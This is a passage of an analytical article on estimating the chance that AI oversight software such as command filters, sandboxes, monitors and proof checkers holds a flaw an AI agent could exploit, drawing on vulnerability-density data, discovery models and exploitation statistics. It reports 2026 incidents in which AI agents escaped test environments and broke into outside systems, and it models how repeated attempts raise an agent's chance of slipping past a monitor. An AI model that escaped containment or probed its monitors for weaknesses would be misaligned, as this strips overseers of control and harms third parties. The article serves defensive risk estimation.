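# Estimating the Chance That AI Oversight Software Contains an Exploitable Flaw

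## What has to be estimated

Oversight software is any program that monitors, contains or checks an AI system or its output. One example is a command filter for an AI agent, meaning a model that acts on a computer instead of only producing text. The filter checks each of the agent's commands before it runs and blocks those that look dangerous. A sandbox confines the agent to a closed-off part of a machine, where it can write files and run programs but, if the sandbox works, cannot reach the internet or anyone else's data. A proof checker uses fixed rules of logic to accept or reject the agent's finished formal proof, either of a theorem or of the claim that a program does what it should.

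The filter is a monitor, oversight software that reads an AI system's actions or output and flags or blocks some of them. The proof checker is a verifier, a program that accepts or rejects work by a fixed standard.

Software of every kind contains mistakes, and a mistake in a filter, sandbox or checker could let the AI system go unchecked. "The chance that the sandbox has a flaw" can mean several things. The obvious way to estimate it is to count flaws in a reference class, a set of past programs whose record serves to predict the new one, but the available counts measure different versions of that chance.

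An estimate has to cover the program as deployed, including its settings, because a wrong setting can let an AI agent out even if the code has no flaws. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported in December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown flaw, whereas Anthropic's own models used a connection that somebody had left open by mistake. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model reached the internet and then entered real systems. Flawless sandbox code would not have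 prevented Anthropic's incidents, and counting coding mistakes would not have predicted them.

### Ordinary code and trained models

Sandboxes and proof checkers are usually ordinary code. A defect is a mistake at particular lines of code that can make the program behave wrongly. The same input will normally trigger it every time until a programmer removes it. A vulnerability is a defect that someone could use to break a security property, such as that nothing inside the sandbox can open a network connection. Many defects are not vulnerabilities, such as one that only garbles a filter's error messages.

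A filter can also be ordinary code, such as a list of forbidden commands, or it can be a trained model that scores each command for danger. Ordinary code either has a flaw or doesn't, and people are uncertain which. A trained model has no line of code that contains the mistake. It misjudges some share of commands, and more training changes that share but is not guaranteed to bring it to zero. Asking whether such a monitor "has a flaw" is therefore close to pointless. The quantities to estimate are its error rate and how easily the agent can deliberately produce commands that it misjudges.

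### Four events and the chain between them

Four events tend to hide behind the word "exploitable":

1. **A flaw exists.** The program as deployed contains at least one vulnerability.
2. **This adversary can exploit it.** A vulnerability is exploitable if a given adversary can reach it and use it in the program as deployed.
3. **The adversary finds it within a given search effort.** Search effort is the skill, time and computing power that goes into looking. Stumbling on the flaw counts as finding it.
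4. **The adversary uses it.**

Each event can happen only if the one before it has happened, so the probability of the last is a product (the bar means "given that"):

P(used) = P(exists) × P(exploitable | exists) × P(found | exploitable) × P(used | found)

The product is exact and doesn't assume that the factors are independent. With invented numbers, 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.009, so one person can put the chance of a flaw at 90% and another can put the risk at about 1% without disagreeing. The first factor depends only on the program, but the other three also depend on the adversary and change when a developer puts a more capable model inside the same sandbox.

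**Existence.** The relevant data are counts of flaws per thousand lines of code and histories of flaws that people later found in proof checkers. Both are underestimates because they include only the flaws that somebody found. *Vulnerability Abundance* (Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, 2026) proves that a single program can have infinitely many vulnerabilities, but this adds almost nothing to the estimate. The proof uses a 622-line program written for the purpose, which emits a new module with five flaws on every run, so that k runs give 11 + 5k flaws. The paper answers the charge of tautology by saying that the proof concerns existence and that the origin of the flaws is irrelevant to their number. That is a fair reply, but the proof doesn't show how many flaws to expect in a filter whose programmers were trying to avoid them.

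**Exploitability.** An attacker can use a flaw only if some input the attacker controls makes the program run the flawed code. Yan, Kucuk and colleagues illustrate this in *A Bayesian Cognitive Approach to Quantifying Software Exploitability Based on Reachability Testing* with a toy program in which a flawed function runs only when the first ten bytes of a file satisfy an arithmetic condition. About one random file in 256 satisfies it, and an automatic test-file generator reached the function within a second. If the condition had depended on something outside the attacker's control, the attacker could not have exploited the flaw.

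Their paper also gives the rule for learning from a search that comes back empty. Let P be one's belief that no path to the flaw exists, α the chance that the search reports no path when there is none, and β the chance that it reports no path when there is one. After an empty search the belief becomes

Pα / (Pα + (1 − P)β)

Suppose P is 50%, the search never raises a false alarm (α = 1), and it misses a real path 40% of the time (β = 0.4). One empty search raises the belief that the flaw is out of reach to 71%, and a second raises it to 86% if it has different blind spots. If both searches miss the same things, the second adds nothing. Further empty searches can never raise the belief to 100%, but finding a single working path reduces it to zero. Yan and colleagues point out that for a large program, nobody may be able to confirm that a target is unreachable. This also makes β hard to measure,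 because a search tool's record of misses includes only the paths that some other search eventually found.

Data on finding flaws come from bug bounties, AI searches, automated testing and red-team exercises that tracked their costs. An older benchmark is a RAND Corporation study, cited by Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos, of flaws that attackers knew about and vendors did not. These flaws lasted 6.9 years on average, and turning one into a working attack took a median of 22 days. The 22-day figure covers human specialists who already had the flaw, so it excludes the time needed to find it. It also predates the use of AI systems for this work.

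**Use.** The public record has the most data on use, but it is also most misleading here. The standard catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities is the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025) cites a finding that attackers have been observed using about 5% of vulnerabilities. The US government's list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited in real attacks held 1,228 entries in December 2024, against roughly 260,000 CVEs, or 0.5%. That list includes only flaws that affect government or critical infrastructure and have a fix available, which explains at least part of the gap. Other counts collected by Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos put the share at 2.6% in 2019 and at about 6%. They attribute the spread mostly to the number of published vulnerabilities, which grows by 38% to 61% a year while the number attacked stays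 fairly flat. The percentage can therefore fall only because more unattacked flaws are being published.

Using 5% as P(used | found) in the chain would be a mistake. The figure is the share of all published flaws that attackers used, so it combines the chances that a flaw is exploitable, found and used. It also counts only observed use, and as Mell and Spring write, "we cannot measure what we cannot see". And it describes criminals and spies who can choose among hundreds of thousands of flaws in the world's software and mostly use the profitable ones. The low rate of use in the public record reflects that choice, which an agent inside a sandbox lacks because it has only one program to attack.

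The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a statistical model that many security products use, estimates the probability that someone, somewhere, will be observed exploiting a given CVE in the next 30 days. It does not estimate the chance that a particular installation will be attacked or that an attack on it would succeed.

For an AI system, P(used | found) depends on the system's aims and training and on the likelihood of detection. Records of attacks by people provide almost no evidence about this probability. Much of what follows therefore concerns the first three factors, whose product is the chance that the adversary obtains a working exploit.

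### Three formulas

Suppose the expected number of flaws in a program is λ. Cut the program into N small pieces, each with a chance λ/N of containing a flaw, independently of the rest. The chance that every piece is clean is (1 − λ/N)^N, which approaches exp(−λ) as the pieces get smaller. This is the Poisson model, and in it

P(at least one flaw) = 1 − exp(−λ)

If a filter is expected to contain two flaws, the probability that it contains at least one is 1 − exp(−2), or 86%. If each flaw independently has a 10% chance of being exploitable by the agent, the expected number of exploitable flaws is 0.2, and the probability of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.2), or 18%. For the whole program, P(exploitable | exists) is therefore 18/86, or about 21%, which is about twice the rate for a single flaw. Nearly all published figures are per flaw, and they are easy to confuse with figures per program.

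Real flaws cluster, because one careless author or one misunderstood specification produces several. Clustering makes the Poisson figure too high for a given average. If half of the filters had four expected flaws and the other half had none, the average would still be two, but the chance that a random filter has a flaw would be 49%. Uncertainty about λ has the same effect.

The rule of three applies when testers have run n independent trials without a single failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives p ≈ 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. So

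with 95% confidence, the failure rate is below about 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If the true rate were 0.1% or higher, the chance of seeing no failures in that many trials would be at most 5%. Concluding that the rate is 95% likely to be below 0.1% would also require a prior belief about the rate. The bound also assumes that the trials resemble the inputs the program will receive in use, but an adversary does not choose inputs at random.

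The last formula gives the chance that an adversary gets through at least once in k independent attempts, each with probability p of success:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If testers run a monitor through 3,000 trials without a miss, the 95% upper bound on p is about 0.1%. At that bound, an agent that makes 1,000 attempts to get something past the monitor has a chance of 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once. The clean record therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only chances above 63%. Lowering the bound on the agent's overall chance to 1% for the same 1,000 attempts would take about 300,000 clean trials, or 300 per attempt.

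The formula makes the strong assumption that attempts are independent, which suits trained models better than ordinary code. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a sandbox has a hole the agent would find on its first try, and a 90% chance that it has none. After 1,000 attempts the chance of escape is still 10%, because every attempt faces the same sandbox, but the formula with p = 0.1 would give near certainty. If a trained monitor's errors are roughly independent from one input to the next, the chance of at least one miss does grow with each attempt.

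Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs failed, or about one in 23,500, but the failures were more clustered than we would expect if every run had the same independent chance of failing. Four of the six came from a single test scenario and reached the same organisation, and all six depended on internet access that should have been closed. The failure rate in that scenario must have been far above one in 23,500, while a properly sealed environment would not have had the same route out.

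## Counts of flaws per thousand lines of code

Software engineers measure the quality of code by its defect density, the number of known defects divided by the program's size in thousands of lines. Alhazmi, Malaiya and Ray, in *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Systems*, carried the measure over to security in 2005. For a program of S thousand lines with V vulnerabilities, of which people have found K, they define

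vulnerability density = V / S

known vulnerability density = K / S

residual vulnerability density = (V − K) / S

The public record gives only the known density, which is what "vulnerability density" nearly always means in practice. In a program that has been in use for years, developers have fixed most of the known flaws, so attackers are left mainly with the residual ones. In a newly written monitor, all the flaws are residual because nobody has found any yet. The known density that an old program accumulated over its whole life is therefore the natural guide to a new program's residual density, though it is probably an underestimate.

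Both the number of flaws and the number of lines depend on how they are counted. *A Systematically Empirical Evaluation of Vulnerability Discovery Models* (Nguyen and Massacci, 2013) describes a memory flaw in the Firefox browser that has one entry in Mozilla's own advisories and three in the US National Vulnerability Database. Under the CVE rules, as Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos summarise them, flaws that programmers can fix independently get separate numbers, and each product that contains the same mistake gets a further number. When counting lines, some tools exclude only comments, while others also exclude declarations and lines containing only a brace. Counting methods alone can change the result by a factor of three, though the differences between programs are far larger.

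### Operating systems, browsers and phones

The most careful early count is *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006), which followed 15 versions over 7.5 years of OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long put security first. Ozment and Schechter combined the flaws listed on OpenBSD's security page and in four public databases, then searched old source code by hand for the version that introduced each flaw. Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 87 (62%) were already in the first version studied. Code unchanged since that version still made up at least 61% of the lines in the last one, so the old code had roughly its proportional share of the flaws. It took at least 2.6 years for people to report half of these 87 flaws, and longer if some remain unfound.

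The code added or changed in each version had between 0 and 0.033 reported vulnerabilities per thousand lines, and the average across all the code was 0.00657. Three of the four versions with no reported flaws were among the last four releases, which people had had little time to search. Version 2.4 had the highest density, with 14 flaws in about 420,000 lines. Five of the 14 were in two cryptographic components that were new in that version. Ozment and Schechter suspect that code with a security function contains more vulnerabilities, attracts more people looking for them, or both. Oversight software also has a security function, which is a reason to take the 0.033 figure seriously.

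Alhazmi and colleagues counted flaws in Windows and in Red Hat Linux, a commercial version of the free Linux operating system, as of early 2005:

| System | Lines (millions) | Known vulnerabilities | Per thousand lines | Share of known defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 95 | 15 | 50 | 0.0033 | 1.00% |
| Windows 98 | 18 | 66 | 0.0037 | 0.66% |
| Windows NT 4.0 | 16 | 179 | 0.0112 | 1.79% |
| Windows 2000 | 35 | 170 | 0.0049 | 0.27% |
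| Windows XP | 40 | 88 | 0.0022 | 0.08% |
| Red Hat Linux 6.2 | 17 | 118 | 0.0069 | 5.63% |
| Red Hat Linux 7.1 | 30 | 164 | 0.0055 | 4.34% |

The densities differ by a factor of five, but the shares in the last column differ by a factor of seventy. Most of that spread seems to come from the defect counts. The Windows XP count is 106,500 bugs in a test version, many of which Microsoft presumably fixed before release. The Red Hat count comes from a public bug tracker and gives about 0.12 defects per thousand lines, whereas Ozment and Schechter cite an estimate of 3 to 6 for well-written code. People sometimes estimate the number of vulnerabilities as 1% to 5% of all defects. For a 50,000-line program with 3 to 6 defects per thousand lines, this gives 1.5 to 15 vulnerabilities. Starting from vulnerability counts at least avoids having to guess this percentage.

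In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD count to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox. They found 263 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD and 1,630 in Firefox. For each point in time, they also counted the flaws that were present in the software but discovered only later. This retrospective residual density averaged 0.0039 per thousand lines for OpenBSD and 0.046 for Firefox. Some of the twelvefold difference must be due to greater effort to find flaws in Firefox, since it has more users and its makers pay outsiders for reports. In both projects, the overall density fell over the years as developers fixed old flaws, but the density in newly written code fluctuated without a clear trend. A new monitor consists entirely of new code, so it starts without the benefit of years of fixes.

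Android, Google's phone operating system, has much higher figures. Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022) puts the historical density above 1 per thousand lines in many components written in the older languages C and C++. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) gives about 1,000 per million lines for memory-safety vulnerabilities alone, which are mistakes that let a program read or write memory it shouldn't touch. For Android code in Rust, a newer language that prevents most such mistakes, the estimate is 0.2 per million lines. That estimate rests on a single flaw, which Google caught before release, in about 5 million lines. With one event, the 95% upper bound on the expected number is about 4.7, so the Rust density could be close to 1 per million, still a thousand times lower than the figure for C and C++. Rust gives much less protection against logic errors, though, and would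 not prevent a programmer from omitting a check for one kind of command in a command filter.

Automatic scanners give the highest counts. In *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of PHP Web Application Security*, Doyle and Walden ran one on weekly snapshots of 14 web applications from 2006 to 2010. The density of warnings fell from 28.12 to 19.96 per thousand lines, and individual applications ranged from about 2 to over 200. The scanner found roughly ten times as many vulnerabilities as the public databases listed for these programs. When Doyle and Walden checked its warnings by hand in two applications, 18% were false alarms. They did not try to exploit the rest, so the count measures suspicious code more than exploitable flaws. Part of the tenfold gap also comes from the CVE rules, which merge flaws of the same type in the same version into one entry.

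### Fitting a curve to past finds

A vulnerability discovery model is an attempt to get from the flaws people have found to the flaws that remain. The analyst plots the cumulative number of finds against time, fits a curve and extends it. In the logistic model of Alhazmi and Malaiya, the rate of discovery depends on the number found so far, y, and on the number still left:

dy/dt = A·y·(B − y)

B is the total number of flaws that people will ever find, and A sets the speed of discovery. The factor y stands in for the product's growing popularity, which attracts more searchers. The solution is an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, steepens, then flattens towards B, so fitting it gives an estimate of how many flaws are left. The exponential model leaves out popularity and makes the discovery rate proportional to the number of flaws left, which gives y = N(1 − exp(−rt)), where N is the total.

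Very different totals can fit the same data. In *Modeling the Vulnerability Discovery Process*, Alhazmi and Malaiya fitted both models to Windows XP, which then had 88 known vulnerabilities, and both passed a standard test of fit. The logistic curve gave a final total of about 108 and the exponential one a total of about 5,629. When rt is small, N(1 − exp(−rt)) is almost exactly the straight line Nrt, and the XP finds lay close to a straight line. Such data determine only the product Nr, here about two finds a month, so almost any large N fits if r is small enough to match. The exponential fits to Windows 95 and Red Hat 6.2 also gave totals of about 5,630, although these systems had different records, so the number probably reflects the starting point of the fitting software. Alhazmi and colleagues instead got a logistic total of 88 for Windows XP, which would have meant that no vulnerabilities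 were left to find.

Dividing each of these totals by XP's 40 million lines gives a flaw density. If a new 50,000-line program had the same density, its chance of containing at least one flaw under the Poisson model would be 10% for a total of 88, 13% for 108 and 99.9% for 5,629.

Nguyen and Massacci tested eight models on 30 releases of four browsers, refitting them each month and comparing their forecasts with later counts. They rejected two models outright. A straight line forecast best in the first year after a release, and the logistic curve did in the second and third years. Forecasts were less accurate the further ahead they reached. Because a straight line rises without limit, the model that works best for new software can't estimate the total number of flaws in it.

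Discovery models also performed poorly on more recent data. De Gregorio (2026), in *Qubes OS Security in the Public Record*, studied 109 security bulletins for Qubes OS, a desktop system that runs each group of programs in its own virtual machine. The best discovery model's forecasts of the next year's bulletin count were off by 2.68 on average, while using the mean of the last three years was off by 2.67. The comparison covered only ten forecasts, so it could have missed a modest advantage for either method. The model estimated a final total of 241 bulletins, with a 95% interval from 160 to 729, which would leave between 51 and 620 still to come.

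Ozment and Schechter tried seven models on OpenBSD and found one acceptable. With it, they estimated that people had found 67.6% of the flaws in the original code. But the model is a logarithmic curve, which has no upper limit, so it is hard to say what total the 67.6% refers to. Their simpler finding is more reliable. Reports of flaws in the original code fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. Even that decline could reflect less searching, since the reports don't record how many people looked or for how long.

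All of these methods need years of data on flaws found in the program itself. A monitor finished last month, whose code outsiders can't see, has no such history, so its estimate has to come from the flaw densities of other programs.

### A 50,000-line monitor

Suppose a monitor has 50,000 lines of ordinary code, not counting any trained model inside it, and the same density of flaws as OpenBSD 2.4.

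expected flaws = 50 × 0.033 = 1.65

P(at least one flaw) = 1 − exp(−1.65) = 81%

If the developers could do the same job in 5,000 lines, the expected number would be 0.165 and the chance 1 − exp(−0.165), or 15%. This is the usual numerical argument for keeping security code small.

The calculation assumes that the number of flaws grows in proportion to the number of lines, and the evidence for that is mixed. Ozment and Schechter found no significant correlation between the amount of new code in a version and its number of flaws (p = 0.18). But they had only eight versions, and the correlation they measured was positive, at 0.53, so the test could easily have missed a real relationship. In the web applications that Doyle and Walden studied, the number of scanner warnings rose roughly in line with size. Shi and colleagues found the highest densities in small modules. But one flaw in a 500-line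 module is already 2 per thousand lines, so a list of the highest densities will tend to pick out small modules by chance alone.

If the AI system could exploit one flaw in ten, an invented rate, the expected number of exploitable flaws in the 50,000-line monitor is 0.165, and the chance of at least one is again 15%. If instead the OpenBSD reports covered only a tenth of the actual flaws, the expected number is 16.5, and at least one is practically certain. With both adjustments, the expected number of exploitable flaws is back to 1.65 and the chance of at least one is 81%. Neither factor of ten is well known, and the chance ranges from 15% to near certainty depending on which of them applies.

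The starting density matters as much. The figure of 0.033 flaws per thousand lines is the highest among OpenBSD's 15 versions. At the average of 0.00657, the monitor has 0.33 expected flaws and a 28% chance of containing at least one.

### Clustering

Because flaws cluster, the Poisson figure of 81% is too high. The negative binomial distribution allows for clustering by letting the expected number vary from program to program around a mean μ, with a dispersion parameter k that is smaller when the variation is greater. The chance of at least one flaw becomes

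P(at least one flaw) = 1 − (1 + μ/k)^(−k)

With μ = 1.65 and k = 0.5, this is 1 − 4.3^(−0.5), or 52%, compared with 81% in the Poisson model. When k is 0.5, the expected number of flaws varies widely between monitors. It would be below 0.75 for half of them and above 6 for one in twenty. A monitor known to contain at least one flaw would contain 3.2 on average, compared with 2.0 in the Poisson model. If one flaw in ten is exploitable, clustering has little effect, lowering the chance of an exploitable flaw from 15% to 13%.

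At OpenBSD's average density, version 2.4 should have had about three vulnerabilities, but it had 14. The Poisson chance of 14 or more is about one in a million, so the density clearly was not the same everywhere, although extra attention to the new cryptographic code may explain part of the excess. The OpenBSD data understate how strongly flaws cluster, because Ozment and Schechter merged related flaws reported within a few days of each other.

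De Gregorio looked for clustering in the Qubes bulletins and found none beyond a lasting rise in their number around 2015. The 95% upper bound on the extra variation in the quarterly counts corresponds to a k of about 4.8, which would lower the monitor's chance of containing a flaw only from 81% to 76%. But this is weak evidence about how much monitors differ from one another, because it comes from the timing of bulletins within one project, and a bulletin can cover several flaws. So 52% remains a reasonable illustration of the chance under strong clustering.

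### Unreported flaws and borrowed code

Researchers have argued for two decades about whether undiscovered flaws are sparse or dense, a question Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos trace to the security analyst Dan Geer. If flaws are sparse, each repair makes a program noticeably safer, but if they are dense, one more repair makes almost no difference. The OpenBSD decline suggests that flaws are sparse, while an earlier study by Eric Rescorla suggests that they are dense, since it found roughly constant discovery rates in most of the systems it covered.

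The estimate for the monitor depends on how far the reported density is scaled up to include undiscovered flaws. If people had found 67.6% of the flaws, the expected number in the monitor would rise from 1.65 to 2.4, and the chance of at least one would be 91%. Doyle and Walden's tenfold gap between warnings and public reports suggests a much bigger correction, at least for web applications. However, flaws that thousands of people have missed for years are mostly hard to find, so including them raises the chance that a flaw exists but lowers the chance that an adversary finds any particular one. Multiplying the density by ten while keeping the discovery rate of ordinary reported flaws would therefore overstate the danger. How hard such flaws are to find also changes over time, and AI searches have recently found old ones in heavily tested code.

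The count of 50,000 lines leaves out everything the monitor runs on. Qubes is a good example of how much this matters, because its developers deliberately keep their own security-critical code small. Their window-display code, for example, adds only about 2,500 lines to the most privileged area of the system. De Gregorio traced 87 of the 109 bulletins to components that the Qubes developers had not written, mainly the Xen hypervisor (the program that runs the virtual machines) and the processor. Their own code accounted for the other 22, so an estimate based only on that code would have missed four-fifths of the bulletins.

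Counting every line of every component would overestimate the risk, because many flaws in borrowed code don't affect the program that uses it. Of 464 security advisories for Xen, 113 affected Qubes, which is built on Xen. Shi and colleagues' average for OpenBSD is 0.0039 vulnerabilities per thousand lines. At that rate, ten million lines of operating system would still contain about 39 vulnerabilities that somebody later found, compared with 1.65 in the monitor's own code. If the AI system could reach one in twenty of those 39, the operating system would contribute more to the risk than the monitor does.

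### Choosing the reference class

Every density above comes from some set of programs, and nothing in the mathematics determines which set a new monitor belongs to. The same 50,000 lines give these results in the Poisson model:

| Reference class | Flaws per thousand lines | Expected flaws | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android code in Rust, memory safety only (Vander Stoep) | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 1% |
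| Windows XP up to 2005 (Alhazmi and colleagues) | 0.0022 | 0.11 | 10% |
| OpenBSD, all versions together (Ozment and Schechter) | 0.0066 | 0.33 | 28% |
| Windows NT 4.0 (Alhazmi and colleagues) | 0.0112 | 0.56 | 43% |
| OpenBSD 2.4 (Ozment and Schechter) | 0.033 | 1.65 | 81% |
| Firefox, flaws found later (Shi and colleagues) | 0.046 | 2.3 | 90% |
| Android code in C and C++, memory safety only (Vander Stoep) | about 1 | 50 | near 100% |
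| Web applications, scanner warnings in 2010 (Doyle and Walden) | 20 | 1,000 | near 100% |

The densities span five orders of magnitude. Some rows are easy to discount for a particular monitor. The Rust row covers only one kind of mistake, the last row counts warnings, and the Windows XP row stops when the system was little more than three years old. The Android row for C and C++ is probably the closest match for a C++ monitor that parses complicated files, while a small filter written by security specialists is more like OpenBSD. Discounting rows narrows the range, but people who agree on all the data can still reasonably put the chance of an exploitable flaw at 30% or at 90%.

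Anyone unsure which of several classes applies should average the classes' probabilities, not their densities. With equal weight on OpenBSD as a whole, OpenBSD 2.4 and Firefox, the probabilities of 28%, 81% and 90% average to 66%. Averaging the three densities first would give 76%, which is too high for the same reason that the Poisson figure is too high when flaws cluster.

Human programmers wrote most of the code behind these counts, and much of it is decades old. The table has no close match for a monitor written largely by an AI system. Such a monitor's flaw density could be lower, because the AI can check its own work without tiring, or higher, because people may read the code less carefully. If the monitor oversees the same AI system that wrote it, treating its flaws as accidental is a separate assumption.

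## Public records of vulnerabilities and attacks

Flaw densities help estimate only the first factor in the chain, the chance that a flaw exists. For the later factors, people often use public records of attacks. Attackers are known to have used roughly 1% of recently published vulnerabilities, but this is not the share of all flaws that are exploitable, because it depends on which flaws get into the record and which attacks anyone notices. It would therefore be wrong to apply the 1% to the 1.65 flaws expected in the 50,000-line monitor at the density of OpenBSD 2.4 and conclude that the monitor has a 1.6% chance of containing an exploitable flaw.

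### How a flaw enters the record

Someone who finds a flaw in published software usually reports it to the maker or to a CVE Numbering Authority, an organisation authorised to issue CVE numbers. The authority reserves a number and later publishes a record describing the flaw. The US National Vulnerability Database then distributes the record, often with a severity score.

Many flaws never get a record in the CVE list. When AI tools find flaws in a cloud company's services, the company often repairs them without requesting a CVE number, according to Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*. Other flaws have a number and a public advisory but no record in the list. Empirical Security, a company that helps build exploit-prediction models, counted at least 1,983 of these on 5 October 2026. The CVE system also covers only publicly known flaws in published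 software, as Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos describe it. A monitor that an AI company writes for its own use would therefore normally have no CVEs, however many flaws it contains.

The number of CVEs also depends on who assigns them. The number of exploited CVEs rose sharply from 2024, and VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) links this to three security firms that began assigning CVEs on a large scale to flaws in WordPress plugins (website add-ons). The rise could therefore have happened without the plugins becoming less secure.

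A known exploited vulnerability is a flaw that evidence shows has been used in a real attack. The evidence may come from an investigation of a break-in or from sensors that record hostile traffic. To add a flaw to a list of these vulnerabilities, the list's maintainers must learn of the evidence and decide that the flaw is within the list's scope. The US government's list, kept by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), has a narrow scope. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on exploited flaws, accepts evidence from many more places. In the first half of 2026, 79 different sources were the first to report an attack on some flaw. VulnCheck also runs decoys, which are real vulnerable machines that record the attacks they receive. The decoys recorded attacks on 61 of the flaws that VulnCheck added in that half-year, and CISA had listed only 12 of them.

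### Counts for 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, published *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* in September 2026. According to Markovic, the group counted 5,045 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. It recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January through August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. It saw attackers use 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, or one in 431.

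Google separates zero-days, which attackers exploit before a fix is public, from n-days, which they exploit afterwards. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that zero-days rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026, while all exploited flaws rose from 10.5 to 18. This implies that n-days rose from about 3 a month to about 7. Google's researchers suggest that attackers may be using AI tools to work out flaws from their published fixes.

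VulnCheck added 495 known exploited vulnerabilities to its list in the first half of 2026. Of these, 23.43% showed signs of exploitation on or before the day the CVE was published, down from 28.93% in 2025. The median time from publication to evidence of exploitation also fell, from 120 days to 80. VulnCheck puts the overall exploitation rate at 1.4%, about half its peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Compared with the previous half-year, the number of exploited flaws rose by 10% and the number of published ones by 45%, so the rate fell even though more flaws were exploited.

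VulnCheck also checked 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, which VulnCheck describes as roughly the same as the overall rate of 1.4%. With only 14 events, the 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 2.2%. The two rates are also calculated differently. The 1.3% is the share of a fixed set of flaws that attackers have used so far, and many of those flaws are recent. The 1.4% is the number of newly exploited flaws of any age divided by the number of newly published ones. There is no sign in the data that attackers prefer AI-found flaws, but a moderate difference in either direction is possible.

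### Why the counts differ

VulnCheck's list grew by about 82 flaws a month and Google's by about 18, partly because VulnCheck also counts older flaws. It includes any flaw with new evidence of exploitation, whenever the flaw was published, and 148 of its 495 were more than a year old. Greig (2026), in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*, describes Google's 141 flaws as both disclosed and exploited during the eight months.

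The age of the flaws can't explain the whole gap between VulnCheck's count and Google's. For 191 of VulnCheck's flaws, the evidence of exploitation came no later than 31 days after publication, so nearly all of them were new. Those flaws alone average 32 a month, almost twice Google's figure. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the different sources the two organisations use. Two firms that specialise in WordPress, Patchstack and Wordfence, were the first to report 90 of VulnCheck's 495 flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group bases its annual count of zero-days on its own research and public reports it considers reliable, and warns that the count may not include all exploitation.

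Other counts vary even more. Flashpoint, another security company, reports 239 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026 in its *Global Threat Intelligence Report* and says that CISA identified 82. Jacobs (2025), in *Introducing EPSS Version 4*, reports evidence of exploitation for around 12,000 vulnerabilities every month.

| Source | Period | Exploited flaws | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
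| CISA (from Flashpoint) | January to June 2026 | 82 | New entries relevant to US government or critical infrastructure, with a remedy available |
| Google | January to August 2026 | 141 | Flaws disclosed and exploited in the period |
| Flashpoint | January to June 2026 | 239 | Flaws on the company's own list |
| VulnCheck | January to June 2026 | 495 | New evidence of exploitation, whatever the flaw's age |
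| EPSS data (Jacobs) | A typical month, early 2025 | about 12,000 | Detected attempts, including failed ones |

The last row is much larger because it includes old flaws that attackers try month after month. It also counts attempts on targets that had already installed the fix. An exploitation rate quoted without naming the list is uncertain by a factor of at least six.

### Predicting attacks in the next 30 days

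The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses a machine-learning model to recalculate its 30-day probabilities daily. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, a 2025 comparison of scoring systems, the model's inputs include the vendor, the flaw's age, words in its description, online mentions and whether exploit code is public. Security companies with large sensor networks supply the attack data for training, but neither the data nor the model is public.

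The developers deliberately leave past attacks out of the inputs because a flaw may be under attack even if sensors haven't recorded it. When they tried including past attacks, the model gave very low scores to every flaw without a recorded attack, which made it worse at predicting new attacks. Leaving them out makes the scores too low for flaws already under attack. Mell and Spring quote the developers as advising users to ignore the score once there is evidence of exploitation.

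Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports how well EPSS ranks exploited flaws above other flaws, as measured by its developers. Random guessing would score about 0.025, and a perfect model would score 1. On data from May 2026, version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5, released that June, scored 0.633.

An outside test of version 4 gave more modest results. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) took 38,368 CVEs published between March and December 2025 and looked up each one's EPSS score 30 days after publication. CISA added 40 of these CVEs to its list over the following 180 days, and 16 of the 40 were among the 5% with the highest EPSS scores. Selecting 5% by severity score found five, and selecting 5% at random would have found two on average. For CVEs published in the first three months of 2026, selecting by EPSS found 3 of 11 and selecting by severity found 4, but these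 numbers are too small to show which was better.

People who use EPSS usually judge it by coverage and efficiency. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) defines coverage as the share of exploited flaws that the selection includes, and efficiency as the share of selected flaws that attackers exploit. In the 2025 test, coverage was 40% and efficiency was 0.83%, so a security team that checked all 1,919 selected flaws would have found 16 that CISA later listed and missed 24. The test is somewhat unfair to EPSS, which predicts observed attempts within 30 days, not CISA listings within 180. It also left out 92 flaws that CISA had already listed by day 30. It tested only the ranking, so it doesn't show whether attackers try to exploit 10% of the flaws with a score of 10%.

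One flaw in the test had an EPSS score of 0.035 a week after publication and 0.638 at 30 days, although the flawed code had not changed. Scores change like this because EPSS estimates what attackers around the world will do, which depends on publicity and available tools as well as on the flaw. A flaw in a private monitor has no CVE, so it gets no EPSS score.

### NIST's estimate of past attacks

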